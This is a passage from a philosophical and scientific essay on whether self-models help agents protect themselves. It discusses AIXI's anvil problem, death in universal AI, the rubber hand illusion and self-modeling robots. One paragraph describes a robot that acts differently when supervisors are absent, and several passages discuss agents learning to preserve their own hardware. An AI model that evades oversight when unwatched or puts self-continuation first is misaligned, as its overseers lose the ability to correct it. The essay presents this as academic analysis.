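Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν)

as large as possible. The sum runs over all the environments ν. The weight of an environment is w(ν), and V(π, ν) is the total reward that the plan would earn there on average, with later rewards usually counting for less. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan and then repeats the whole calculation. No computer could carry this out, so AIXI serves as a theoretical standard.

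*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but doesn't think the game is running his mind. AIXI similarly assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its decision procedure. It is also harder to compute than any environment it considers, so none of its hypotheses can contain an exact copy of AIXI.

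Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, develops an objection to this that he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky. A robot running a close approximation of AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. It could accurately predict that the anvil will flatten the computer, yet have no hypothesis in which this would stop it from making choices. If its camera lens is often dirty, it might even expect to see better without the camera.

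Like the leaking robot JP-B4, AIXI can have a correct description of a machine without connecting that description to itself. In AIXI's case, the description can leave out that AIXI's future choices depend on this machine.

### Learning to fear the anvil

Bensinger's essay is a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia first suggests using a scanner to report the states of the robot's transistors, so that the robot can learn how its hardware relates to its surroundings. Bensinger replies that the robot would only learn to predict the scanner's reports. It would still assume that its future actions will follow from its memories by the usual rule, whatever happens to the transistors that store them.

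Xia's next reply in *The Problem with AIXI* is more promising because it no longer depends on changing what the robot believes. A supervisor can lower the reward as the robot starts to lift the anvil, and raise it as the robot backs away from a volcano. After several such lessons, a good learner should generalise to dangers it hasn't met. It will avoid the anvil because it expects less reward, without needing to understand that it would otherwise die.

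Bensinger has several answers. Some dangers give no warning, and a robot that rescues climbers can't stay away from cliffs. The training also teaches the robot what its supervisors consider dangerous, so it may ignore a threat they would miss. A clever robot will notice that punishments come only when a hand is near the button, and may test what happens at the cliff's edge when nobody is around. It may also suspect a large reward at the bottom of the cliff, unless it has learned to expect a punishment big enough to outweigh that reward.

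These are real difficulties, but a robot with a self-model would face many of them too. Knowing that its choices depend on a computer would not tell it which mushrooms corrode circuits. People also rely on supervision for a long time. A parent commenting on the essay wrote that their children would have been maimed or killed long ago without precautions and constant watching.

Bensinger has a better answer, based on learning from others. A person who sees an anvil kill someone concludes that anvils are dangerous to her too, because she counts herself as a person. AIXI can learn exactly what anvils do to other machines, but it has no hypothesis in which it is a machine of that kind. A self-representation therefore helps a system protect itself by letting it treat others' fatal accidents as evidence about itself.

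However, AIXI might learn something equivalent in another way. One commenter on Bensinger's essay described a single AIXI agent running on several machines that are in different places and share their data. When a machine is destroyed, the agent can no longer observe or act in that place. It could learn from this that losing machines reduces its control, and therefore its rewards, and protect the ones that remain. Another commenter objected that the agent might predict a blank input from one place without seeing why that matters to its goals. But if its rewards depend on what it does there, the loss should affect them.

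In the same discussion, Bensinger wrote that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without a conception of death but eventually arrived at one. The agent on several machines can partly do so by learning from the loss of some machines, but it has to extrapolate from those losses to the loss of the last one. An agent with only one body has no such losses to learn from, although injuries might serve a similar purpose.

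### Death as missing probability

The dispute so far assumes that AIXI has no hypothesis about its own death. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found a place for death in its mathematics. Some of the programs that AIXI considers may never produce another output, so the probabilities it assigns to its next percept can add up to less than 1. Suppose that after a certain action it gives a green light a probability of 0.7, a red light 0.2, and everything else zero. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability of death. In general, the probability of death after an action a is

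L(a) = 1 − Σ P(e | a),

where the sum runs over every percept e that the agent could receive. Death here means that the agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions.

They prove that for an agent that maximises expected reward, this missing probability is equivalent to a state the agent can never leave, where every reward is zero. The agent behaves as if death were worth zero, although it doesn't represent that value anywhere.

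Two theorems follow for an agent that knows its true environment and has at least one option whose value is not zero. If its rewards are never negative, it will not take an action that leads to certain and immediate death. If they are all negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available. Martin and colleagues sometimes state the second result for non-positive rewards (zero or below), but their formal theorem uses strictly negative ones. If rewards could also be zero, dying might have the same value as staying alive.

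A small example shows how the choice reverses. Suppose each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before it. An agent can stay on a safe path and receive 0.5 at every step forever, or it can take a path that pays 0.5 once and then kills it. The safe path is worth

0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5,

and the fatal path is worth 0.5. The agent takes the safe path.

Subtracting 1 from every reward makes the reward for each step −0.5. The safe path is then worth −5 and the fatal path −0.5, so the agent chooses to die. Subtracting a constant from every reward usually changes no preference, but it does here because death produces no reward to subtract from, so its value stays at zero. If the environment had an explicit death state whose reward also fell from 0 to −1, the agent would still choose to live.

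| Rewards | Value of the safe path | Value of the fatal path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per step, nothing after death | 5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 per step, nothing after death | −5 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 per step, −1 per step after death | −5 | −9.5 |

The agent that lives and the one that dies make the same predictions and differ only in their rewards. Neither has a self-model. The missing probability would be the same size if the agent's hardware were working but its environment were about to end, so even if it could be described as representing the agent's prospects, it doesn't distinguish the two cases. Bensinger made a similar point in the comments on his essay, where he said that a program that halts predicts the end of everything, not a world that goes on without AIXI. The difference may not matter for avoiding death, since the agent loses its future rewards in both cases, but it would matter to an agent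 that wanted to repair its hardware or leave something behind.

The theorems don't fully answer the anvil objection, because they apply to an agent that already knows which actions are fatal, and the objection was that AIXI might fail to learn this. Another result by Martin and colleagues makes learning look harder. Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be in either of two environments, which differ only in that one is safe and the other carries a 10 per cent risk of death at every step. The chance of surviving 20 steps in the risky environment is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. An agent that survives 20 steps will therefore put the probability that its environment is risky at only about 11 per cent, even if it is.

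The agent can't collect the evidence that would correct it, because that evidence is its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that in a risky environment, AIXI's estimate of the danger on its actual path tends towards zero if it goes on surviving. It can still treat actions it never tries, such as jumping off a cliff, as dangerous. An agent that could treat other agents' deaths as evidence about itself could avoid this problem, which strengthens Bensinger's point about learning from others.

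### Predicting one's own actions

A self-model may reduce the computation planning takes, even if a planner can do without one. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues) defines an agent called Self-AIXI, which predicts its own actions as well as its environment. Self-AIXI compares only the options for its next action and estimates the value of each by predicting what it will do afterwards, whereas AIXI searches through every possible continuation of every action.

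Suppose a robot has to cross a ravine. Walking along a narrow beam is worth 10 if the robot slows down halfway, and nothing if it doesn't, because it falls. A detour is worth 6. AIXI searches through the plans, finds that the best one is to take the beam and slow down halfway, and takes the beam. Self-AIXI estimates the probability that it will slow down. If its estimate is 0.5, the beam has an expected value of only 5, so it takes the detour. If experience on other beams raises the estimate to 0.9, the expected value is 9, so it takes the beam.

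Self-prediction does functional work here, because changing the prediction changes whether the robot risks the beam. If we deleted self-prediction from Self-AIXI, the agent could not value its next action. Yet AIXI chooses at least as well without self-prediction, though it needs a far larger search.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's under certain conditions. One condition is, roughly, that the agent's expected shortfall after actions it doesn't take is not much larger than its shortfall after those it does. This excludes robots that always take the detour and so never find out that they would have slowed down on the beam. Catt and colleagues conjecture but don't prove that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in unusual cases. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally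 well in two. Self-prediction therefore seems to help when computation is limited, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to improve on unlimited planning.

Self-AIXI is still only partly embedded in its environment because, as Wyeth and Hutter note, it treats its own policy and the environment as independent. If it sees an anvil crush a similar robot, it will revise its beliefs about anvils and robots but not its predictions of its own actions.

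### Putting the agent into the world it predicts

The obvious remedy is to use one set of hypotheses for actions and percepts together. Wyeth and Hutter examine an agent of this kind, which they call joint AIXI, in a very simple environment where each percept repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model assigns to the whole correct sequence of percepts falls to zero. Rescaling the model's probabilities so that they always add up to 1 lets the agent learn any deterministic environment. It is not known whether this also works when the environment involves chance.

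The failure may be less serious than it sounds, because the proof uses a sequence of actions chosen to defeat the model, and joint AIXI might never choose that sequence itself. The rescaling also has a drawback that Wyeth and Hutter don't discuss. It makes the probabilities always add up to 1, so the agent can no longer use missing probability to allow for death, as Martin and colleagues do.

Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which uses a mathematical device called a reflective oracle to include agents like itself among its hypotheses. It is still an idealized agent with unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to its own hardware. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further and described an agent that is only a pattern of bits inside the computation that runs its universe. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem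 that comes from being part of the world, but they doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on Self-AIXI and reflective oracles. Its agents consider hypotheses about whole universes, each describing both the agent and its surroundings. Such a hypothesis can in principle include an event that changes how the agent will act, which is what Bensinger found missing in AIXI. What the agent learns about itself can also change what it expects of the world, and vice versa.

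Meulemans and colleagues are mainly interested in what this adds when an agent meets others like itself. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its twin's choice as fixed will defect, since defecting earns more points whatever the twin does. An agent that expects its twin to choose as it does will compare 3 with 1 and cooperate.

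Cooperating can be the better choice even when the copies are imperfect. If the other agent makes the same choice with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p), so cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. To estimate p accurately, an agent needs some idea of how alike the two of them are, and a model of itself is one way to get that idea.

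This argument for cooperating relies on evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects, which here is defecting, because neither twin's choice affects the other's. Someone who accepts causal decision theory can agree with every prediction the agent makes and still think it should defect.

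Self-prediction can also protect an agent without raising this dispute. Suppose two robots of the same model meet head-on in a tunnel, and one predicts that it would move to its own left. It can then expect the other to do the same, in which case they will pass safely. It could have learned this by watching other robots, but a robot that can apply its self-prediction to similar machines has a basis for predicting what one will do the first time they meet.

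## Body maps that serve protection

The human brain seems to represent the body in order to protect it, although no theorem shows that protection requires this. The philosopher Frédérique de Vignemont thinks the brain keeps a "protective body map", which it uses to defend the body. According to her "bodyguard hypothesis", a person experiences a hand as her own because the hand is on this map.

The hypothesis links a body map to a feeling of ownership, and either might help to protect the body. The brain could use the map to determine what to defend, while the feeling that "this hand is mine" accompanies the map without contributing to defense. Evidence that people defend whatever the map includes therefore does not yet show that the feeling of ownership makes them do it.

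### One map for using the body and one for defending it

To guide the hand in picking up a cup, the brain needs information about the arm's length and position. De Vignemont calls the representation that supplies this information the working body map. The protective body map marks out the body that threats can harm and guides movements such as flinching and pulling away.

Tool use suggests that the two maps can differ. Cardinali and colleagues (2009) had people repeatedly use a long mechanical grabber. Afterwards they perceived their arm as longer and moved it as if it were longer, even in movements they had never made with the grabber. Their working map had apparently stretched to include the tool. But people don't guard a tool as they guard a hand, and they could hardly use it if they did. In *Mind the Body*, a review of de Vignemont's 2018 book of the same name, Bermúdez remarks that we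 use tools so that they get damaged instead of us. A cook, for example, stirs boiling soup with a spoon to avoid burning a hand.

The rubber hand illusion suggests a difference in the other direction. A participant looks at a rubber hand while one of her own hands is hidden behind a screen, and an experimenter strokes the rubber hand and the hidden hand in time with each other. After a few minutes, many participants say that they feel the touch on the rubber hand and that it seems to be their own. They also judge their hidden hand to be closer to the rubber one than it is. Yet when Kammers, de Vignemont and colleagues (2009) asked participants to reach for the hidden hand, they reached accurately. Threats to the rubber hand, however, provoke a defensive reaction. On de Vignemont's reading, the illusion puts the rubber hand on the protective map and leaves the working map correct.

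She admits that she knows of no study that directly compares the two kinds of movement. Without one, a single map that the brain uses differently for different tasks would explain these results nearly as well. A better test would give the same people the illusion and measure both how they reach and how they flinch.

### Why control does not explain ownership

In *The Bodyguard Hypothesis*, de Vignemont argues against the simpler account that a person's hand feels like her own because she can move it at will. Participants in the rubber hand illusion feel that the rubber hand is theirs even though they can't move it, while a carpenter controls a hammer without feeling that it belongs to his body. Many people with spinal cord injuries also still experience the limbs they can't move as their own.

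The philosopher Michael Martin appeals to sensation instead. He holds that feeling a sensation in a body part already means feeling that the part is one's own. But Miller and colleagues (2018) found that people holding a wooden rod could tell where along its length something had touched it. Some patients also feel touch or pain in a hand they insist is not theirs. Combining sensation with control doesn't help, because people can both control a familiar tool and sense touch on it.

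| | The person feels touch there | The person controls it | The person defends it like a body part | It feels like her own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tool | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rubber hand during the illusion | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disowned hand after brain damage | Sometimes | Rarely | Apparently not | No |

Only defence matches ownership in every row. Gallagher (2017), in *Self-defense*, suggests repairing Martin's account on the grounds that patients who disown a limb have lost proprioception there, the sense of the limb's position and movement. Ownership could then still follow the boundary of proprioception. But de Vignemont cites a patient who could reach for her disowned hand with the other one, which suggests that her proprioception had survived. If sight wasn't guiding her, this one case is enough to refute the rule that ownership follows proprioception.

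A different patient gives the control account more support. In *Body Meets Self* (2020), an interview, de Vignemont, Millière and Serrahima discuss Ian Waterman, who lost touch and proprioception from the neck down but could still feel pain and temperature. At first he could not control his limbs and did not feel that his body was his own. He then learned to move by watching his limbs, and the feeling of ownership came back. His ability to feel pain had not changed, so ownership seems to have followed control.

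De Vignemont replies that the man's body felt alien because the temporary loss of control changed the sensations he still had. The reply is reasonable, but it implies that control helps shape ownership, even if paralysed people show that ownership can survive without it.

### The space just around the body

A defence that began only on contact would often begin too late. The brain therefore also gives special treatment to peripersonal space, the region within about 50 centimetres of parts of the body. A branch swinging back at 2 metres a second crosses this distance in a quarter of a second. De Vignemont describes the defence of this space as a last resort, for threats that a person failed to foresee or avoid earlier.

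Rizzolatti and colleagues (1981) found neurons in a movement area of the monkey's frontal cortex that responded both to touch on the body and to the sight of things near the body. People show a similar link between sight and touch. When they have to say where on the hand they felt a touch, a light near the hand but away from the touched spot makes them slower and less accurate, while a distant light doesn't interfere. De Vignemont proposes that the brain expects nearby objects to touch the body soon and prepares for that touch, and that this expectation competes with the touch that actually occurs.

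The size of peripersonal space depends on what the body can do at the time. Bassolino and colleagues (2015) found that the space around people's right arm shrank after they kept the arm still for only ten hours. Peripersonal space also seems to limit the rubber hand illusion. When Lloyd (2007) increased the distance between the real hand and the rubber one, the illusion dropped suddenly once the rubber hand lay outside this space, rather than fading steadily.

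This result links ownership to the space around the body, called peripersonal space, but the link to defence is less certain because people also use that space for grasping. De Vignemont (2010) notes in *Embodiment, ownership and disownership* that several studies found that using a tool enlarges peripersonal space. If the space were only a margin of safety around whatever the protective map includes, using a tool that nobody defends shouldn't enlarge it.

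This mechanism doesn't require a system to represent itself as itself. A fruit fly flies away from a looming shape, and the shape's size affects how it flies. De Vignemont thinks the fly needs to represent only something like "danger here". That representation need not include the fly, just as the Z-landers' belief doesn't include Z-land.

### Threatening a rubber hand

In the rubber hand illusion, people on average barely agree that the rubber hand feels like their own. De Vignemont cites a study by Longo and colleagues (2008) in which 131 people rated their agreement from −3 (strong disagreement) to +3 (strong agreement). The average was +0.4 when the rubber hand and their own hand were stroked at the same time, and −1.2 when they weren't. De Vignemont adds that a rating might measure how vivid the feeling was or how confident people were in their judgement.

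Reactions to threats are more informative. Ehrsson and colleagues (2007) threatened the rubber hand and found a brain response that they interpreted as anxiety. The response was stronger in people who had rated the hand more strongly as their own. Stroking the real and rubber hands out of sync is a good control, because the participant still sees the same hand, feels similar touches and faces the same threat.

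González-Franco and colleagues (2013) used virtual reality to give people a virtual hand that felt like their own, and then attacked it with a knife. Although participants were told to keep still, electrical recordings showed a strong response in the motor cortex, as if the brain were preparing to pull the hand away.

In the rubber hand experiment, the experimenter changes what the brain treats as part of the body without harming the body, and the defensive response changes too. The saboteur in Ismael's example intervenes in the same way by moving the marker on the chart. Participants know the hand is fake, so their beliefs about it can't explain the response. A body map that wrongly includes the hand can explain it, just as a model that includes a missing leg explains why a robot falls. This is the best evidence that a representation of the body guides its protection.

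However, the participants may partly be giving the experimenters what they expect. In the interview, Millière and Serrahima raise work by the psychologist Peter Lush and colleagues. Lush's team found that people who respond more to hypnotic suggestion also show a stronger illusion, in their behaviour as well as in their reports. Lush also found that people's expectations about the experiment differ between the two kinds of stroking in much the same way as published reports of the illusion do.

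De Vignemont and colleagues record her answer that an illusion can respond to a person's thoughts without consisting of them. Elsewhere she draws a parallel with pain, which gets worse when people expect it to, and cites a follow-up experiment in which telling participants what they should feel, and when, had no effect. This defends the illusion well but is less helpful for the correlation between ownership and alarm, because a suggestible person might both rate the hand as their own and react more strongly to the knife.

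### Hands that people disown

Somatoparaphrenia is a delusion, usually caused by damage to the right side of the brain, in which a person denies that one of their limbs, often the left hand, belongs to them. In a case from 1825, a patient felt as if somebody else's body, or even a corpse, were lying along his left side. If the bodyguard hypothesis is correct, the disowned limb is no longer on the protective map, so the patient should not react when something threatens it.

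Romano and colleagues (2014) tested this by measuring skin conductance, which rises when a person is aroused or anxious. When patients with somatoparaphrenia saw a threat to the hand they disowned, their skin conductance did not rise. De Vignemont's account predicts this result, which complements the rubber hand experiments, in which people respond to a threat to a hand that isn't theirs.

But brain damage affects ownership much less selectively than the rubber hand illusion does. In a review of published cases, Romano and Maravita (2019) found that about 95 per cent of patients with somatoparaphrenia had impaired bodily sensation and 97.5 per cent had impaired movement. Many also pay little attention to their left side. Patients may be less alarmed by a threat to a numb, paralysed hand whether or not they recognise it as their own. A useful comparison group would therefore be patients with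 the same numbness, paralysis and inattention who still say the hand is theirs.

A few patients also feel pain in the hand they disown, and react badly to it. This seems to contradict the bodyguard hypothesis, because they appear to be protecting something that doesn't feel like theirs. De Vignemont replies that one can protect oneself from a pain without protecting the part that hurts. Her example is someone who takes a painkiller for a backache that turns out to come from a kidney infection. The pill relieves the person's suffering, but it hides the symptom and so delays treatment for the kidneys. A patient who complains about pain in a disowned hand may similarly want only to be rid of the pain.

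An experiment can test for this distinction. A patient who wants only relief should accept a painkiller but leave the hand on a hot radiator once it has worked. A patient who moves the hand away from a threat before it hurts is protecting the hand. De Vignemont also has to explain why the pain doesn't restore the hand to the map, since she thinks pain helps give the body its importance. She answers that several factors shape the map and that one alone may not be enough to correct it. That may be true, but unless she can say which factors matter and when, almost any pattern of pain and ownership would fit her account.

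Bradley (2021) argues that these patients still withdraw their limbs by reflex and tend to protect them, so at some basic level they must still experience the limbs as their own. De Vignemont objects that many animals do the same and may have no sense of ownership. She disputes what Bradley counts as ownership but doesn't challenge his description of the patients. If they do protect their disowned limbs, and not only by reflex, that poses a serious problem for the bodyguard hypothesis.

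### Feeling pain and not responding to it

People with pain asymbolia, which also results from brain damage, can feel pain but seem indifferent to it. They can say where on the hand they feel an electric shock and how strong it is, but they don't describe it as unpleasant, cry out, or pull the hand away.

The philosopher Colin Klein thinks these patients feel real pain but have stopped caring about their bodies. In his view, a pain is a command from the body, such as "Don't put weight on that ankle!" People normally obey because they care what happens to their bodies. Someone who no longer cares can still receive the command without acting on it.

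On one rival account, part of the pain itself is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bodily Awareness* (2011) distinguishes a sensory component of pain, which represents its location and intensity, from an affective component, the unpleasantness that motivates people to protect themselves. Nikola Grahek argued that people with asymbolia keep the sensory component but lose the affective one. On this account, a patient may care about her body as much as anyone, but her pain doesn't motivate her to protect it.

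David Bain's account lies between the two. He thinks an unpleasant pain represents a disturbance in the body and represents it as bad for the person. Like Klein, he believes asymbolic patients have stopped caring about their bodies. But he infers that the disturbance no longer seems bad to them, so what they feel isn't normal pain.

A raised fist is a better test of these accounts than a shock, because it threatens the body without causing pain. If patients with asymbolia had lost only the unpleasantness of pain, they should still duck. Clinicians have described some who also failed to react to threatening gestures. This favours Klein and Bain, although damage that blunted fear along with pain could have the same result.

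Klein and Manolo Martínez (2018) proposed that a pain's intensity depends on how highly its command ranks among the person's other motivations. This makes it hard for Klein's account to explain how an asymbolic patient can judge a shock to be strong yet do nothing about it. Klein could reply that the body ranks its command before the person decides whether to obey it, so a pain can be intense even if the person doesn't act on it.

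Asymbolia also tests the bodyguard hypothesis. De Vignemont suggests in her book that the sense of owning one's body consists in caring about it. If so, people who have stopped caring about their bodies should feel that their bodies are alien. But de Vignemont's 2010 list of conditions involving a loss of embodiment doesn't include asymbolia. If the patients do feel that their bodies are their own, then either Klein and Bain are wrong that these patients have lost concern for their bodies, or ownership isn't a form of concern. And if patients who feel this ownership also fail to dodge the fist, the feeling is not enough to make a person protect herself.

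### Living without the warning

People with congenital insensitivity to pain are born with nervous systems that don't process the signals that normally warn of harmful heat, pressure or chemicals. They can feel touch, know where their limbs are and move normally. But they don't notice even severe injuries, so some burn or even amputate their own fingertips, and they often die early.

A patient with pain asymbolia feels pain but doesn't respond to it, while someone with congenital insensitivity to pain never feels it. The absence of pain does not show that the body map is missing, because a person could have an accurate map and still be injured if nothing warned them of the damage.

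De Vignemont suspects that the protective map is faulty too, because she thinks a child may need to feel pain to develop it. She cites a patient who compared his body to a car that one can dent and repair, and said that "the body isn't you, you just inhabit it". He knew where his limbs were and could guide them, so his working map was presumably sound. If de Vignemont is right about his protective map, his condition deprived him of both pain's warning and a normal protective map, so his injuries can't show how much the map alone contributes.

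A visible threat would help show whether someone with congenital insensitivity to pain has an intact protective map. If he sees a brick falling towards his hand, an intact map should make him snatch the hand away even though he has never felt pain. If he pulls away only when he has time to think about the injury it would cause, the map probably did not develop normally.

### Whether the feeling of ownership does any of the work

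The body map could guide protection while the feeling of ownership is only a by-product. In the rubber hand experiments, a change in the map might cause both the alarm and the reported feeling. The two would then correlate just as strongly even if the feeling had no effect on anything.

De Vignemont thinks the feeling does have a function, which is to help preserve the body a person needs to survive. In *Mind the body (3) What is the experience of bodily ownership?*, she compares it with the feeling of familiarity. A person who sees a friend is aware of the friend's importance to her as well as the shape of his face. De Vignemont argues that a person is likewise aware of her body's importance for her survival, and that this awareness *is* her experience of the body as her own. If this awareness is simply how a person experiences what the map does, the feeling has the same effects as the map.

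Bermúdez accepts the protective map but thinks the appeal to a special feeling is a mistake. In his view, a theory must explain how a person experiences her body as something to be protected, and adding an emotional quality to her sensations doesn't explain this. He would make "to be protected" part of what the experience represents. This helps anyone who thinks ownership contributes to protection, because it is easier to see how representing a hand as something to protect could lead to protecting it than how a special feeling could.

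Gallagher also denies that ownership is an extra feeling, but he finds it in all bodily experience and connects it with action in general. Someone who wants to pick up a hammer doesn't first have to look for her hands. When another person touches her hand, she can turn the contact into a touch of her own, as people do in a handshake. Gallagher welcomes de Vignemont's proposal that ownership has a role in self-defence, and suggests that this role may be even more basic in evolution than the others, but he sees no reason to limit ownership to self-defence.

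The rubber hand is still hard to fit into an account this broad because, as Gallagher grants, it seems to play no part in preparing ordinary actions. His account also makes the function of ownership very hard to test, because if the sense of ownership is built into every normal experience of the body, an experimenter can't remove it and leave the rest of the experience unchanged.

De Vignemont's own theory unexpectedly lends some support to the by-product view. Christopher Peacocke objected that if the protective map already represents the body as the person's own, it presupposes what it was supposed to explain, and if it doesn't, the map alone can't explain why the person experiences the body as *hers*. De Vignemont answers that the map contains nothing that means "mine". It serves to track the person's own body and marks it as the one that matters. To experience that body as her own, the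 person also needs a general ability to represent herself, which the map doesn't provide. De Vignemont thinks that some animals probably lack this ability. If they have protective maps, those maps help protect the body without any feeling of ownership.

Another objection to de Vignemont's view is that people often protect bodies other than their own, as when a parent shields a child, and sometimes neglect their own. She replies that such behaviour can result from complex decisions involving beliefs, desires and moral considerations, and that the protective map governs more primitive responses, such as backing away from a barking dog. This answers the objection, but it ties ownership to the responses that seem most likely to start before any feeling occurs.

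A feeling is more likely to matter when people have time to decide. People with xenomelia have a limb, often a leg, that seems to have normal movement and sensation. They know it belongs to them, but it feels alien, and they have an overwhelming desire to have it amputated. De Vignemont doubts that a mere thought could lead anyone to ask for this. If the feeling that the limb is alien leads them to ask, it affects what happens to their bodies. But a fault in the body map might instead cause both the feeling and the desire.

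Hypnosis might separate the feeling of ownership from the body map. Suppose a hypnotist could make a person feel that a rubber hand was her own without any stroking and without any detectable change in the map. If she then stayed calm when someone held a knife above the rubber hand, the feeling would look like a by-product. If she tried to pull the rubber hand away, or called out for someone to move it, it would be more plausible that the feeling helps protect what it makes her regard as hers.

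## Robots and neural networks with and without self-models

Engineers can build a robot or a neural network without a self-model, or build it with one and disconnect the model later. This comes much closer to removing only the self-model than is possible in people, because nobody can take the body map out of a person's brain without changing the rest. Most of the machines engineers have studied walk, follow a ball or sort pictures, and protect themselves only in a weak sense, if at all. They are still useful cases because the experimenter knows exactly what each part connects to.

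### A robot that worked out its own shape

In *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006), Bongard, Zykov and Lipson described a four-legged robot that had to find out how its own parts fitted together. The robot made a movement and recorded how its body tilted. A program then searched for body plans that produced the same tilt in a physics simulator. Since several plans could fit, the robot next made a movement that would produce a different tilt under each plan.

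Suppose two models of the robot's body remain that differ only in whether a certain leg is at the front or the back. The robot learns nothing by bending its other legs, because both models predict the same tilt. If it bends the doubtful leg, one model predicts a forward tilt and the other a backward tilt, so the result eliminates one of them. After several such rounds, the robot used its best model to search for a gait, which let it test bad gaits in the simulator instead of on the floor.

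When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot's movements no longer had the results that its model predicted. The robot revised the model to fit the new results and used it to find a different gait. The model therefore contributed to the recovery, because the robot's choice of gait depended on the body the model described. However, Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that the simulator required knowledge of physics and mechanics, which the makers had to supply.

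The six-legged robot in *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2015) adapted to injury without trying to identify what was broken. Before the robot first walked, a computer built a large map of gaits and the predicted speed of each. After an injury, the robot tried the gait with the highest predicted speed, measured its actual speed, and updated the predictions for similar gaits.

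Suppose the map predicts 30 centimetres a second for gait A, 28 for a very similar gait B, and 22 for gait C, which hardly uses the left front leg. Then that leg breaks. The robot tries gait A and moves at only 5 centimetres a second, so it lowers its estimate for B as well, without trying it. It tries C next, which still works. Cully and colleagues damaged the robot in five ways, some of which left it missing a leg, and reported that it could adapt in less than two minutes.

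The predictions in the map came from a simulation of the intact robot, so the makers had used a model of the robot's body, although the robot did not have to update that model after the injury. The map also meets the definition of a self-model, since it is structured information about what the robot can do, and the robot uses it to predict how well it will walk. Cully's robot models its abilities rather than its shape, which is what Bongard's robot models. Cully's experiment is good evidence that a robot can recover without diagnosing its injury, but it isn't evidence that a robot can recover equally well without any self-model.

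Later robots have needed less help from their makers. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson had robots learn their own shape and movements from short videos of themselves. The robots used what they had learned to plan movements, notice abnormalities and recover from damage. Engineers have not settled on this approach, and *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) still treats recovery both with and without a self-model as viable.

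### Why more joints make a self-model more useful

Kwiatkowski and colleagues used six simulated robots to measure how the benefit of practising inside a self-model grows with the number of joints. When each method had only 1,000 recorded states to learn from, a linear fit to the number of joints accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the benefit.

They conclude that complexity alone can explain 90 per cent of the improvement. That is too strong a conclusion from six bodies that also differ in other ways. A humanoid has many joints, for example, but it also falls over more easily than a four-legged robot. Their physical robot, which had 12 motors, did 3,000 per cent better with a self-model than without one. This figure needs similar care, because the robot never managed to walk forward without a self-model, and almost any success is a huge percentage improvement when the baseline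 is close to zero.

The self-model gave the robots an advantage by letting them learn more from each piece of experience. A robot that learns to walk directly from data mixes facts about its body with facts about the task, so it has to start again when the task changes. With a self-model, it can keep what it has learned about its body. One of the simulated robots learned to walk and then used the same self-model to learn to jump, without collecting any new data. The controller's size does not explain the advantage, since the network that finally drove each robot had only two layers of 64 units and did not include the self-model.

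Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared only undamaged robots. But learning from few attempts should matter even more for a damaged robot, because each attempt risks another fall.

### A model of one's own attention

A system can also model what it is attending to. Attention here means giving some information more influence than the rest. Someone looking for a friend in a crowd may notice that her attention has drifted to a street performer, and pull it back. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano and his colleagues think the brain does this with an attention schema, a simplified model of its own attention. According to their attention schema theory, the brain could still attend to things without the schema, but would control its attention less well. They also think the schema helps people work out what others are attending to, and that the contents of our awareness draw on the information in the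 schema.

Wilterson and Graziano tested the first of these ideas in 2021, in *The Attention Schema Theory in a Neural Network Agent*. Their agent had to follow a ball down a screen full of random black pixels and catch it with a paddle. It could move a small window of attention that removed the noise inside it. Some agents also received a picture of where their window was, which served as the attention schema. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, report that the agents needed this schema to learn to control their attention. However, the experimenters supplied the schema as an exact copy of the window's position, so the comparison could not show that agents would develop such a model on their own. Agents without the schema also lacked information about where their window was, as well as a model.

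Piefke and colleagues therefore gave their agent a blank tool, an extra black square that started at the same place as the attention window and that the agent could then move freely. The agent learned to move the square in a way that carried information about the window. Another network could work out the window's exact position from the square alone 61 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent when the square moved at random and less than 2 per cent by guessing.

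They then interfered with the square in several ways. The agent gained or lost half a point at each step, depending on whether the ball was in the window, and 2 points at the end, depending on whether it caught the ball. The results below are converted from points to percentages.

| What happened to the square | Steps with the ball in the window | Balls caught |
|---|---|---|
| The agent moved it as it had learned to | 97% | 93% |
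| It moved at random | 62% | 49% |
| The experimenters removed it after training | 40% | 28% |
| The agent trained without it | 45% | 29% |
| It always copied the window exactly | 97% | 94% |

Removing the square hurt the agent's performance more than randomising it. Piefke and colleagues prefer randomising as a test because the agent had never learned to act without a square. Giving the agent an exact copy of the window helped no more than the rough hints it had learned to give itself.

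The agent trained without the square is an imperfect matched control for the ablation because it also lacked a memory. These agents had no other memory from one step to the next, and the square gave them somewhere to record what they had just done. The poor results may therefore come partly from the lack of memory. Piefke and colleagues say that a larger network, or one with a memory, might need the schema less. They also trained only one agent at each level of noise, so the difference between two agents could be partly due to chance in training.

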